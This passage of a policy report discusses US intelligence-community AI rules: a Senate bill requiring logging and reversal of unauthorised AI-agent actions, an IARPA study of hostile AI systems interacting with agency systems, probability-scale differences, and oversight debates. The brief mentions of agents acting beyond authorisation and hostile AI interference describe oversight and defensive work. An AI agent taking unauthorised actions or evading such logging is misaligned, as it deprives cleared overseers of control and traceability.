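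The committee treats AI agents more strictly. ODNI would have a year to review how agents obtain access to intelligence, and outside departments couldn't use the community's information in their agents until the review was finished. The review would cover whether agencies can trace each of an agent's actions to a cleared person it acted for. ODNI would also have to consider rules for logging agents' actions and reversing unauthorised ones. The definition excludes systems that only give advice, so these rules wouldn't apply to a drafting assistant unless it was allowed to take actions itself.

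Two sections deal with security. The AI Security Center would offer outside researchers a subsidised test bed, where they could examine commercial models before release if the suppliers agreed. IARPA would study what happens when a hostile AI system interacts directly with the agencies' own, using demonstrations in an isolated environment. The IARPA project would extend the work of TrojAI, which did not cover agents, but would need funding from Congress.

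The bill would also abolish the post of the community's chief data officer. Under Directive 505, that officer sets the minimum standards for documenting training data, so ODNI would have to assign that task to someone else.

The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) lists AI, open-source intelligence and oversight reforms among its priorities. Neither bill had become law by mid-November. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), each of the four previous intelligence acts passed as part of a defence authorisation, and on 17 November Congress still had to negotiate and pass the one for 2027. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending, as Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports. If Congress doesn't finish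 before the new members take office in January, both bills will expire and the committees will have to start again.

### British and Australian practice

British analysts have their own probability scale, so a model could follow the wrong country's rules without anyone noticing.

| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
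| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

A 31 per cent chance of sabotage in Cartagena is "unlikely" on both the American and British scales. A 42 per cent chance is still "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which sounds much more alarming. A language model was probably trained on documents from both countries and may mix their terms. The British scale also has gaps between terms, such as between 35 and 40 per cent, to discourage false precision. A classifier's score can fall in a gap, so someone has to decide in advance which term the software should use.

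Hughes and colleagues recommended that the head of Britain's assessment profession write guidance on communicating the uncertainty of AI-enriched intelligence. They also proposed presenting the technical information in layers, so that a minister with no technical background could read the assessment and those who wanted details of a system's performance and limits could ask for them. This would suit the Cartagena paragraph. The tool's false-positive rate belongs in the text because it affects the judgement, while the prompt and the model version can go in the stored record.

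Australia differs from the United States mainly in who checks an agency's use of AI. Directive 505 has each American agency audit its own AI, with results that its own staff can verify. Congress and inspectors general can also investigate, but the routine audit is internal. Australia's 2020 review and the government's response to it put more emphasis on oversight by parliament and the independent Inspector-General. An outside inspector can ask why an agency planted no test errors among its drafts, a question the agency's own auditors may be reluctant to raise.

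### How quickly to adopt AI, and whether to rewrite the standards

The new American memorandum favours speed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from governance first to adoption first. CIA Director Ratcliffe argued for that approach when he announced the agency's reorganisation. According to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, he said the CIA would take "smart risks", experiment and correct course, because a risk-free approach "doesn't exist". The Special Competitive Studies Project, which hosted Ellis's speech, also wants faster adoption.

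Ratcliffe is right that waiting carries risks. An analyst without good search tools may miss a crucial report, and no directive requires anyone to record that failure. But an agency can correct course only if it discovers its mistakes, which requires records of what each tool produced and whether it was right. Audits, labels and logs are therefore part of his method, even if they slow the first few months. Some approvals could be quicker, since a tool that fixes spelling hardly needs the same review as one that drafts key judgements.

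Privacy advocates have the opposite worry. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Whether that is fair depends a good deal on the policies the memorandum told officials to write. If those policies keep independent testing and a duty to report failures, the main change may be that agencies adopt tools faster. If they drop those requirements, agencies will also learn less about how the tools perform.

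Authors at Harvard's Belfer Center want ODNI to rewrite Directive 203 for AI. The best reason to do so is that parts of it assume a human author. Analysts must be aware of "their own assumptions and reasoning", and it is hard to say who meets that duty when a template produces a report without human involvement.

Much of the directive works as it stands, however. The standard on sources already covers methods, which can include a classifier or a language model. The definitions of "likely" and "unlikely" can stay the same when software writes the sentence. ODNI could add an annex requiring analysts to give a tool's error rate when a judgement depends on that tool, keep the draft and the passages it came from, and name the person who accepted the conclusion.

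The timing may matter more than the form. If Congress passes the Senate's bill, ODNI could add to the standards but not contradict them. A future director could not relax them to suit what the tools can do, but a requirement that proved useless would also be harder to remove.
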